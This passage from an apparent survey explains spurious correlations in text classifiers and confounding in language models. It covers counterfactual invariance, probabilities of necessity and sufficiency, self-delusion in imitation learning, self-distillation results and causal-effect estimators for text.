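| The pizza wasn't disappointing | positive | 25% |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative | 25% |
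| The pizza wasn't delicious | negative | 25% |

Half the sentences with "delicious" are positive, as are half of those with "wasn't". No single word predicts the label, so this is what Gardner and colleagues call a competency problem. But changing either the verb or the adjective always flips the sentiment.

Real reviewers negate fewer than half of their sentences. If they use negation in 10% of positive and 10% of negative reviews, then 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, even though nobody has done anything biased. If they use negation to soften criticism, so that it appears in 25% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones, then 83% of the reviews with "wasn't" are negative. Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators too much for such correlations. For every word in the grammar to be uninformative, the dish must be independent of the sentiment, and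 negation must occur in exactly half of the reviews of each kind. A larger grammar would add more conditions, so perfectly uninformative words would be extremely rare.

### Labels and predictions

Counterfactual invariance can describe a model as well as a label. In Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, a predictor f is invariant to a property Z if

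f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been had Z been z. A model that fails this condition relies on Z. (The definition has also led to penalties that discourage such reliance during training.) Whether a model ought to satisfy it depends on the label. If the correct sentiment never changes with the dish, a sentiment classifier's output shouldn't either.

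Veitch and colleagues consider predicting from a product review's text how many readers will vote it helpful. Positive reviews may get more votes because books attract both cheerful reviewers and readers who vote a lot, in which case product type is a confounder. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Veitch and colleagues call the association between a review's sentiment (Z) and its votes purely spurious only if, given Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence, the rest of the text does not help predict the votes. If enthusiasm leads to longer, more detailed reviews that earn more votes, this condition fails and the association is not purely spurious.

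It also matters whether the text or the label came first. Eisenstein's grammar treats the text as the cause of the label, as if an annotator read each review and then judged it. In SNLI, the label came first, and crowdworkers were instructed to write a hypothesis that fit it. Editing "nobody" out of a hypothesis afterwards cannot change that instruction, though it can change the label a new reader would choose. Whether the edit changes the label therefore depends on whether "label" means the instruction or the reader's judgement.

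### Necessary but not sufficient

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He keep the broad use of "spurious" but divide spurious features into two kinds. They borrow two quantities that Tian and Pearl (2013) discuss in *Probabilities of Causation* in connection with lawsuits and medicine, such as the probability that a patient exposed to a chemical would have stayed healthy without it.

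The probability of necessity applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature:

PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that have neither. It is the probability that putting the feature in would produce the label:

PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

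Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) stands for the label the text would have if the feature were set to xᵢ. Joshi and colleagues average both quantities over contexts and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

For sentiment, "Titanic" scores about zero on both necessity and sufficiency, since swapping in another film or adding the title to a review usually doesn't change the label. There are exceptions, such as "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". In one of the paper's NLI examples, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Both features count as spurious by the definition, but a good model should ignore "Titanic" and must use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

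The researchers estimated a feature's necessity by masking it, having a language model fill the gap with a different word, and labeling the result themselves. On a sample of 20 examples, the estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for a punctuation mark.

The figure for overlap depends heavily on how one edits the text. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and breaks the entailment, but it also changes who paid. Changing "The actor" to "An actor" also reduces the overlap, but the entailment holds. If edits must preserve the meaning, overlap looks irrelevant rather than necessary. Joshi and colleagues call it necessary because a random replacement is more likely to change the meaning than to preserve it.

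The definition of sufficiency gives "wasn't" a spuriousness of zero in Eisenstein's grammar, even though a model that answered "negative" whenever it saw "wasn't" would be wrong half the time in the balanced version. PS is calculated only over texts with neither "wasn't" nor a negative label, such as "The pizza was delicious". Putting "wasn't" into any of them makes it negative, so PS is 1. The formula leaves out sentences that are already negative, such as "The pizza was disappointing", which "wasn't" would turn positive. The problem is milder in longer texts, since adding "not" somewhere in a glowing review often leaves it positive.

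Tian and Pearl prove that word frequencies alone do not determine these quantities, even without confounding. In the balanced grammar, half the sentences with "wasn't" are negative, and so are half the sentences with "was". Tian and Pearl's bounds then allow the necessity of "wasn't" for a negative label to be anything from 0 to 1, although the grammar makes it exactly 1. The frequencies would determine the necessity under monotonicity, the assumption that adding the feature never moves a text away from the label. "Not" violates this assumption because it turns bad reviews into good ones as well as the reverse, and assuming monotonicity here would give a necessity of 0.

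### Experiments on the two kinds of feature

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of feature behave differently. For an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, so that a quarter of the examples had the marker and 90% of those were labeled neutral. For a necessary feature, they mainly used word overlap.

It is easy to test whether a model uses an irrelevant feature by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. This test doesn't work for a necessary feature, because changing it should change the output. One can instead hold the feature fixed and vary the label, as the HANS test does with complete word overlap. But then something else in the sentence must also vary, and that change may cause the model's errors. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur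 in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI high overlap, entailment | MNLI high overlap, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large scores 93.6% on natural MNLI pairs where word overlap is misleading, so overlap alone cannot drive its answers. Joshi and colleagues attribute much of the difference between its MNLI and HANS scores to constructions such as the passive and "Probably the artists saw the authors", which HANS uses and MNLI rarely contains. However, the MNLI score may overstate the model's ability, because a negation in the premise can reveal the label of many overlapping pairs that are not entailments. In pairs with 80% overlap, a new word could also reveal the label.

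Next, they balanced the labels within groups of MNLI examples, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on another. The model did about equally well on examples with and without "!!". But models trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in their training data. This failure probably reflects missing knowledge more than a remaining shortcut, since a high-overlap pair may require knowing that "the whole week" is "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Still, the result shows that equal label counts are not enough to make a model perform equally well across groups.

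Joshi and colleagues also tried deleting each feature from the model's internal representation of a text. They used iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and then removes the information that classifier used. After around 300 rounds, overlap was hard to detect, and accuracy had fallen sharply on the examples where overlap is misleading. Removing "!!" did little harm. These results fit the idea that a necessary feature is hard to separate from others the model needs, but so many rounds may also have destroyed information unrelated to overlap.

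When balancing does help, the model may still represent the feature. The researchers measured how easily a probe could recover it (a higher score means easier). After they balanced the training data by discarding examples, the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2, while the score for overlap hardly moved, from 3.5 to 3.6. Experiments on artificial number sequences showed the same pattern. In one task, the symbol 2 was irrelevant to the label, and it became harder to recover as its correlation with the label weakened. In another, adding or removing a 2 always flipped the label, and the 2 remained easy to recover even when the correlation was zero. But two methods that change the training objective instead of discarding examples left the score for "!!" close to where it started, at 42.9 and 48.5.

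Debiasing has therefore not necessarily failed just because a feature can still be recovered. Tests that delete words call for the same caution. When only nouns and verbs remained, three of the current models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. They attribute this to the loss of cues such as "not" and "never". But the meaning also depends on those words, so a careful reader would do worse without them too.

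Necessity and sufficiency can be measured for a model's output as well as for a correct label. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had Claude, GPT and Gemini models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers. For necessity, they changed one fact about a client and recorded how often the recommendation changed. For sufficiency, they kept that fact, marked the other 17 as unknown, and recorded how often the recommendation stayed the same. This version of sufficiency avoids the problem with "wasn't", which doesn't determine the sentiment on its own. Among the three facts each model listed as most influential, the rankings by necessity and by sufficiency correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.35).

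### What domain knowledge has to decide

Gardner and colleagues, Eisenstein, and Joshi and colleagues would all object to a model that labels a text based on one word, regardless of the rest. None of them considers a director's name a good reason to call a review positive. They all judge correlations by something outside the training data: what a competent speaker would do, a causal model of how texts get their labels, or the labels that altered texts would have. Gardner and colleagues come closest to a purely statistical criterion, but they still have to decide what counts as a single feature and which tasks require understanding.

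As Joshi and colleagues note, the word "not" is correlated with contradiction in NLI for two reasons, its meaning and the crowdworkers' habits. A good model should use the word, but give it less weight than training on these data would produce. Counting words and labels can't show how much of the correlation comes from each source, because that takes knowledge of English and of how the dataset was made. Eisenstein points out a similar gap in his own criterion. It treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike because changing either changes the sentiment, although only "delicious" expresses sentiment by itself. He suggests preferring features that each inform only a few labels across many tasks, but doesn't develop the idea.

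Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the model's purpose. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 4% used a causal definition. More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was not something a human would use (18%), with some papers giving several reasons. These standards can conflict, and the first is incomplete until someone specifies which new data, since any correlation fails on some data. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether a film's genre is a legitimate clue to its rating. Genre might be legitimate for a studio forecasting how audiences will receive a comedy, but not for a website that wants to know what one reviewer thought of it.

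## What hidden causes do to a model that generates text

Unlike a classifier, a language model generates text, and each word it generates becomes part of the input for predicting the next. This creates a kind of confounding that does not arise with classifiers, because people write from knowledge that their text does not show. For example, someone who writes that a shop is open until ten has usually checked, so in the story that follows, the shop is rarely found closed before then. The writer's knowledge influences both the sentence and what comes after it, but a model can generate the same sentence without anyone having checked the hours.

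### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) reduce the problem to a game in *Shaking the foundations*. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens a box. Suppose someone fits a model to many records of this game that include which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

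Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box the expert opens and O what is inside. The expert is always right, so P(A = 1 | Θ = 1) = 1 and P(A = 1 | Θ = 2) = 0. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model therefore predicts the prize with probability 1, and about the expert it is correct.

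If the model chooses in the expert's place, it has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in the chosen box, although the true probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, in which the model treats its own output as evidence, as if someone who knew the answer had produced it.

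The error disappears if the choice counts as an intervention. A box picked without knowledge of Θ is equally likely to be box 1 wherever the prize is. Call that probability Q. It replaces P(A = 1 | Θ) in Bayes' rule and cancels:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (Q × ½) / (Q × ½ + Q × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = P(prize | Θ = 1, A = 1) × ½ + P(prize | Θ = 2, A = 1) × ½ = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The last line is the adjustment formula, with Θ as the confounder. We could not have estimated the 0 in it from the records, because an expert who is never wrong never opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. Positivity therefore fails, and we get the 0 from the rules of the game instead.

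### An expert who is sometimes wrong

Suppose instead that the expert picks the right box 90% of the time. After the model's own choice of box 1, conditioning gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9

The model now assigns the prize a probability of 0.9, but the true chance is still ½. In general, if the expert is right with probability q, the model predicts q, so its error is larger for better experts and zero only for an expert who guesses.

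In this game, the mistake lasts until the box is open, but it can last much longer when feedback is noisy. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 first and wins nothing.

| | Probability that machine 3 is the best |
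|---|---|
| Before playing | 1/5 |
| After the loss, with the choice as evidence | (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3 |
| After the loss, with the choice as an intervention | 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13 |

Losing on machine 3 makes it look better, because the expert's habits count six to one in its favour against any other machine, while a loss counts only three to one against it. Each loss therefore doubles its odds. In one simulated run, the model played machine 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. Two of the three runs that used conditioning settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs that used interventions, the model played the best machine almost every time in the last five rounds.

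### Training with an expert at hand

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the expert's next move, samples its own move from them, and adds that move to the history. The expert, who knows Θ, then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model's loss is −log P(expert's move). Because the model samples its moves without knowing Θ, it learns over many games not to treat them as evidence of what the expert will recommend next, and to use the rewards, which are informative, instead.

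This requires an expert who can respond to the model's moves, and recordings of an expert aren't enough. If the model picks machine 3 where the recorded expert picked machine 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording that starts with machine 3 doesn't help, because a different machine may have been best in that game. A larger collection has the same problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings requires added assumptions about the hidden variable. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a later proof that models trained on their own moves can eventually match an expert who has private information, while models trained only on the expert's moves pick up confounded features.

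No correction is needed when nothing is hidden. If the record includes the prize's location before each choice, P(O | Θ, A) equals P(O | Θ, do(A)), because the choice adds no information about Θ. The two probabilities are also nearly equal when Θ is easy to infer from the rest of the record.

An expert is not always necessary if the model can be trained on the results of its own actions. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) built a game around a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the secret code were the same in every game and five changed. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on games by experts who knew the full code, then measured the error in its predictions that the lock would open. After further training on the model's own games, with its failures marked as failures,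 the error fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The model found the code about as often as before (17.1% of the time, against 16.3%), so its predictions improved much more than its play.

### From boxes to words

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to language models with a four-word example. A user supplies the first word, the model generates the second, the user supplies the third, and the model has to predict the fourth. Let θ now stand for whatever the writers of the training text knew or intended but did not write down. A model trained on human text in effect infers θ from all three words:

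P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(θ)

Since the model produced the second word itself, the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) should be left out. Including it makes the model treat its own word as if someone who knew θ had written it. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In the training text, most people who name an author know who it is, so after writing the name, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

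Only experiments can show how much this matters in practice. Developers usually train chat assistants partly by scoring the model's own outputs. Douglas and colleagues argue that this should reduce self-delusion, but their experiments used only small models and games. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reviews work that found language models often stay consistent with their earlier errors even when this contradicts the facts. Self-delusion would produce that behaviour, but so would other mechanisms.

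In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that call software tools. As with the slot machines, failure made the models more likely to repeat a choice. When the transcript recorded that a call had failed, the probability of choosing the same call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that the text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect.

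Gumaan attributes this to copying, the tendency of language models to repeat strings already in their input. The 83% figure doesn't distinguish copying from self-delusion, because a self-deluding model would also respond to the call itself. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. This result is more informative, because a description probably preserves some of the evidence about what the caller knew, but it gives the model no string to copy. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most probable output makes the same call again when it gets the same input. Forgetting a choice differs from treating it as an intervention. In the slot-machine example, forgetting the first round would leave machine 3 at 1/5, while treating the choice as an intervention lowers it to 1/13.

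*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Fourteen models without extended reasoning were on average 64.5% less successful at reaching the right answer when the error was in their own reply. On Ortega and colleagues' account, a model should give its own words less weight as evidence than the user's, and these models did the opposite. But some errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, where the question alone determines the answer and no hidden knowledge is involved. Tsui attributes the gap to training data in which writers rarely correct themselves. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% without retraining.

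### Learning from a writer who has seen the answer

The experiments on repeated errors leave the cause open because nobody controlled what the writers of the training text knew. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) controlled it. They had a 7-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems with and without a worked solution in view, then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers from one condition or the other. The table gives its accuracy afterwards on two years of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and on an easier test.

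| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 92.2% |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 65.5% |

Every answer in both sets was correct. But a writer who has the solution doesn't need to look for mistakes, and a model that imitates such a writer may stop looking for its own. On a sample of 100 problems, the average number of words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 to 9 when the writer could see the solution. The answers were also about 12,000 tokens long in one set and 2,000 in the other. Short examples might teach a model to stop too early regardless of what their writer knew, so we can't attribute the whole loss to hidden knowledge.

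Kim and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation, which resembles counterfactual teaching. The model writes an answer, and at each step a copy of the model that has seen the solution supplies its probabilities for the next word. When the copy had the full solution, this training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem provides no rewards along the way. The imitator in the slot-machine game can learn from its winnings which machine is best, but a model solving a mathematics problem has to find its own errors, and a teacher that knows the answer seldom shows how to do that.

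The same method improved results in chemistry, and the drop in mathematics was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning behind it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that the harm comes from the kind of information the teacher has, not from self-distillation itself.

A student model can also pick up its teacher's certainty. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to state how confident they were in their answers. After one form of self-distillation, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on science questions rose from 90% to 97%, but its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%, so the gap narrowed from 59 points to 48. Confidence rose and the gap narrowed in all eight combinations of model, subject and training method. These figures support the claim that certainty carries over, but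 they show that most of the overconfidence predated the self-distillation.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence in the training target with the share of the student's own attempts that were correct, which depends only on what the student can do without the solution. Qwen3-8B ended up 12 points underconfident. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the related result that, under one common training objective, a student can at best match the teacher's average over everything the student can't see. In the prize-or-frog game, that average is ½ for each box.

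### What text can teach about causes

Much text describes interventions. Laboratory reports describe what someone did to a sample and what happened next, and programmers write posts about which change fixed a bug. Pearl's argument that passive observation cannot reveal the effect of an intervention therefore does not necessarily confine a model trained on text to correlations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data when somebody only reads about them.

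They tested what a network could learn from such records. Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new set of causes and effects. An expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and then chose the intervention that would raise a given target variable the most. The network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network run its own experiments on systems where D was the main influence on E or lay on the main causal path to it. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched rules based on correlations. To do this, it had to intervene on the variables during the test rather than only watch them.

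This result is compatible with the prize-or-frog argument. Lampinen and colleagues' expert starts out ignorant and discovers the structure where the learner can see it, so the recording contains everything the expert's later choices depend on. This is close to the case with no hidden confounder, whereas Ortega and colleagues' expert knows the answer from the start.

Explanations can help even when the observations are perfectly confounded, because they can supply an assumption that the data cannot. In another task, the objects that earned a reward were unique in colour, shape and texture, so observation alone could not show which property mattered. When the researchers later separated the three properties, networks that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

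Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples of experiments to find out which of an object's three properties earned a reward. In these examples, the right answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could still handle new cases where the third was right, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

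All these systems were small, with a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that confounding is harmless to passive learners. Their results also don't contradict Pearl's theorem, because the network learned how to discover causes by experiment, and the experiments it ran at test time supplied the information that correlations lack.

### Tests of causal knowledge

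Working out causes from correlations alone is different from using a record of an experiment. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, reports results on Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. Each problem lists which variables are correlated, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose that burglaries and earthquakes are each correlated with alarms but not with each other, and that nothing else is involved. Then both must cause alarms, since any other arrangement would normally make burglaries and earthquakes correlate too. Seventeen language models did little better than chance. Fine-tuning helped on problems like those in the training set but not on ones that differed from them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

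The adjustment formula also requires someone to name the confounders, which depends more on knowledge of the subject than on logic. Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested this with the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Among men who received a placebo, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points higher for those who took it less regularly. The pills had no active ingredient, so most of the difference must come from confounding. Adjusting for the variables chosen in 1980 reduced the difference to 9.4 points, and a reanalysis with better variables and methods reduced it to 2.5.

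Huntington-Klein and Murray gave GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 172 variables, 60 of which were very unlikely to be confounders. The prompts described the situation without naming the trial, although a separate check had shown that GPT-4o and Claude had information about it. When asked directly, the three models labeled between 59% and 72% of the variables as confounders. They correctly identified most of the confounders on the 1980 list. Only GPT-4o accepted at least half of the confounders added in 2016, and the other two models accepted the unlikely variables more often than the 2016 additions.

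The researchers also asked separately whether each variable was related to taking the pills and to dying. This raised the share of supposed confounders to between 82% and 94%. Claude and o1-preview labeled nearly everything on the experts' lists as confounders, but they labeled the unlikely variables as confounders almost as often.

A model that disagrees with the experts may still be right, since the experts' lists of confounders changed between 1980 and 2024. But the models' answers also varied with the order of the multiple-choice options, which does not affect whether a variable is a confounder.

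## Correcting for a known confounder by statistics

Researchers who have identified a confounder and recorded its value for each text can sometimes correct for it without collecting more data. They can correct either an estimate of how one feature affects the label or a classifier trained on the data.

*Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how smoking (the treatment) affects life expectancy (the outcome). Occupation may influence both. If nobody recorded it, the researcher can try to infer it from people's social media posts and adjust for it. The adjustment formula works if the set of variables adjusted for blocks every back-door path, a route that links treatment and outcome through a cause of the treatment, and contains no effects of the treatment.

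Researchers estimate a word's effect on a label by taking the word as the treatment, the label as the outcome, and the rest of the text as a record of the confounders. This assumes that the text came before the label, as when annotators rate finished comments. In SNLI, the label came first and influenced the choice of word, and adjusting for the other words can't correct for that.

### A word as the treatment

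Wang and Culotta used matching, which compares each treated case with the most similar untreated one. For each sentence containing a word, they removed the word and used BERT to represent up to five words on either side. They then looked for the most similar context in a sentence without the word. With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of word w is

τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

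where s is a sentence with the word, s* is its match and N is the number of such sentences. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" matched "it works under the direction of kevin". Both sentences are positive, so the pair contributes 0. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so that pair contributes 2.

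The second pair also shows how matching can go wrong. The context stops five words after "rare", but whether it is good or bad that such films are rare presumably depends on the rest of the sentence. Many words also have no close match.

Wang and Culotta therefore combined the estimated effect with measures of match quality in a second classifier, which they trained on a few hundred words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random genuine word as more likely to be genuine than a random spurious word, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scores ranged from 0.657 on Kindle reviews to 0.823 on Wikipedia comments. In the film-review version, the average similarity of the matches had a larger coefficient (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8), so much of the classifier's success may come from something other than the causal estimate.

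Removing the words this classifier flagged raised the same kind of score by up to 20 points on film-review sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, and by up to 30 points on Kindle reviews. Removing them lowered the score by about 20 points where the spurious word pointed to the right label. Those sentences were more common, so the overall score fell.

*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) compared three estimators that use all the texts instead of matched pairs. Let T indicate whether the word is present, X be the rest of the text, and Y be the label.

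The simplest estimator averages g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) over the texts, where g(X, T) is an outcome model trained to predict the label. If "kill" nearly always appears among other violent words, its estimated effect may include theirs.

Propensity weighting starts from the probability that a text like X contains the word, e(X) = P(T = 1 | X). Each text gets the weight

α(X, T) = T/e(X) − (1 − T)/(1 − e(X))

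so a text counts for more when the presence or absence of the word is surprising. Bansal and Sharma use these weights to correct the outcome model's errors:

effect = average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + average of [α(X, T) · (Y − g(X, T))]

Dividing by an estimated probability makes the weights sensitive to small errors in that estimate. If one in a hundred similar comments contains "kill", a comment that contains it gets a weight of 100. If the model instead estimates the probability at one in two hundred, the weight doubles to 200.

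The last estimator keeps the correction but learns the weights directly, by choosing the function α that minimises

E[α(X, T)² − 2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))]

This works because, by the Riesz representation theorem, the right weights turn a weighted average of any suitable function f(X, T) into the average of f(X, 1) − f(X, 0). The latter expression contains no propensity, so it avoids division by a small number.

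Bansal and Sharma checked the estimates against a known effect. They put an artificial marker before online comments, made it correlate with how toxic each comment seemed, and drew new labels so that the marker raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.5. The table gives the average error with BERT. Lower overlap means that the comment more nearly determines the marker.

| Overlap | Outcome model | With propensity weights | With Riesz weights |
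|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.204 | 0.473 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0.174 | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.116 | 0.132 | 0.001 |

The Riesz weights did not always improve the estimate much. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, their error at 1% overlap was 0.156, compared with 0.170 for the outcome model.

Bansal and Sharma then applied the estimator to real words in a toxicity dataset. Of the comments containing "guys", 58% were toxic, but the estimated effect of the word was about zero. The estimated effect was 15 percentage points for "racist" and 22 for "gay". They suggest that the figure for "gay" may reflect bias among the annotators, since the word is not toxic in itself. But the estimate would also be too high if the model missed hostility in the rest of the comment, and it could not be checked because the true effect was unknown.

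### Text that gives the treatment away

Politeness is harder to remove from a text than a single word, because it is spread over the whole text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Topic and writing level may affect both politeness and the reply. Adjusting for the entire text would avoid the need for a complete list of such confounders, which nobody has, but the text also determines whether the email is polite. P(polite | text) is therefore always 0 or 1, so positivity fails for every email.

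More data does not help, because no rude email has the same text as a polite one. Summarising the text more coarsely restores some overlap but may lose a confounder. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how richer text helps to account for confounding, while its many dimensions weaken positivity.

Gui and Veitch's answer is to discard whatever only reveals the treatment. They reduce each text to two numbers,

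η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X))

where Q(0, X) is the expected outcome if the email were rude and Q(1, X) the expected outcome if it were polite, with the confounding parts of the text unchanged. Emails that share both forecasts are comparable for this purpose, and the two numbers needn't reveal which of them were polite. Gui and Veitch train DistilBERT with separate outputs for polite and rude texts, estimate the probability of politeness from the two forecasts alone, and combine the results much as in the corrected estimator above.

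The forecast of how a polite email would fare if it were rude comes from an output trained only on rude emails, so it is reliable only if polite and rude emails are otherwise similar. The proof assumes that the confounding parts of the text do not determine politeness. If only lawyers wrote politely, and only about contracts, the method would have no polite emails by other people or on other subjects to compare with rude ones.

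Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music with simulated outcomes. Under strong confounding, the average bias was 0.33 to 0.55 with an outcome model alone and 0.05 to 0.09 with their method. In one setting with weak confounding and little noise, their method had a higher bias than the outcome model (0.114 against 0.076). Their method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the outcome model's intervals.

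Gui and Veitch also analysed real complaints to a US financial regulator. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, they were 20 points more likely. Gui and Veitch note that the new sign fits intuition, which is some reassurance but little evidence that the 20-point estimate is accurate.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, generate replies with a language model rather than using existing texts. As the model writes, they amplify one of its internal features, which they locate with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Replies count as treated if the feature is strong and untreated if it is weak. The two groups still need adjusting because amplifying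 one feature usually changes others. But the full embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text, predicts the treatment almost perfectly, so they remove the treatment information from it.

Their solution is to predict each number in the embedding from the treatment and subtract the prediction:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − x̂ⱼ

This restores overlap, but it can also hide the confounding without removing it. Suppose amplifying politeness also makes replies longer, so that polite replies average 120 words and rude ones 100. After each group's average is subtracted, a polite reply of 120 words and a rude one of 100 both have an adjusted length of zero. Comparing them still mixes the effect of politeness with the effect of 20 extra words.

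Feldman and colleagues allow for this in their error bound. They prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ limits how much the other features still differ between treated and untreated texts with the same adjusted embedding, and L is how sharply the outcome can respond to such differences. In the example, δ is 20 words. The bound is therefore useful only if the amplification left most other features unchanged. In simulations on 607,500 generated texts, the subtraction greatly reduced the error compared with using the full embedding. However, the researchers computed the simulated outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, so the outcomes could not depend on the average differences that the subtraction removes.

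Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, study treatments outside the text, such as whether someone reads an article on a phone or a computer. The article's topic may influence both which device the reader uses and whether they share the article. The text doesn't determine the treatment, but a detailed embedding still reduces overlap because it makes each article different from every other.

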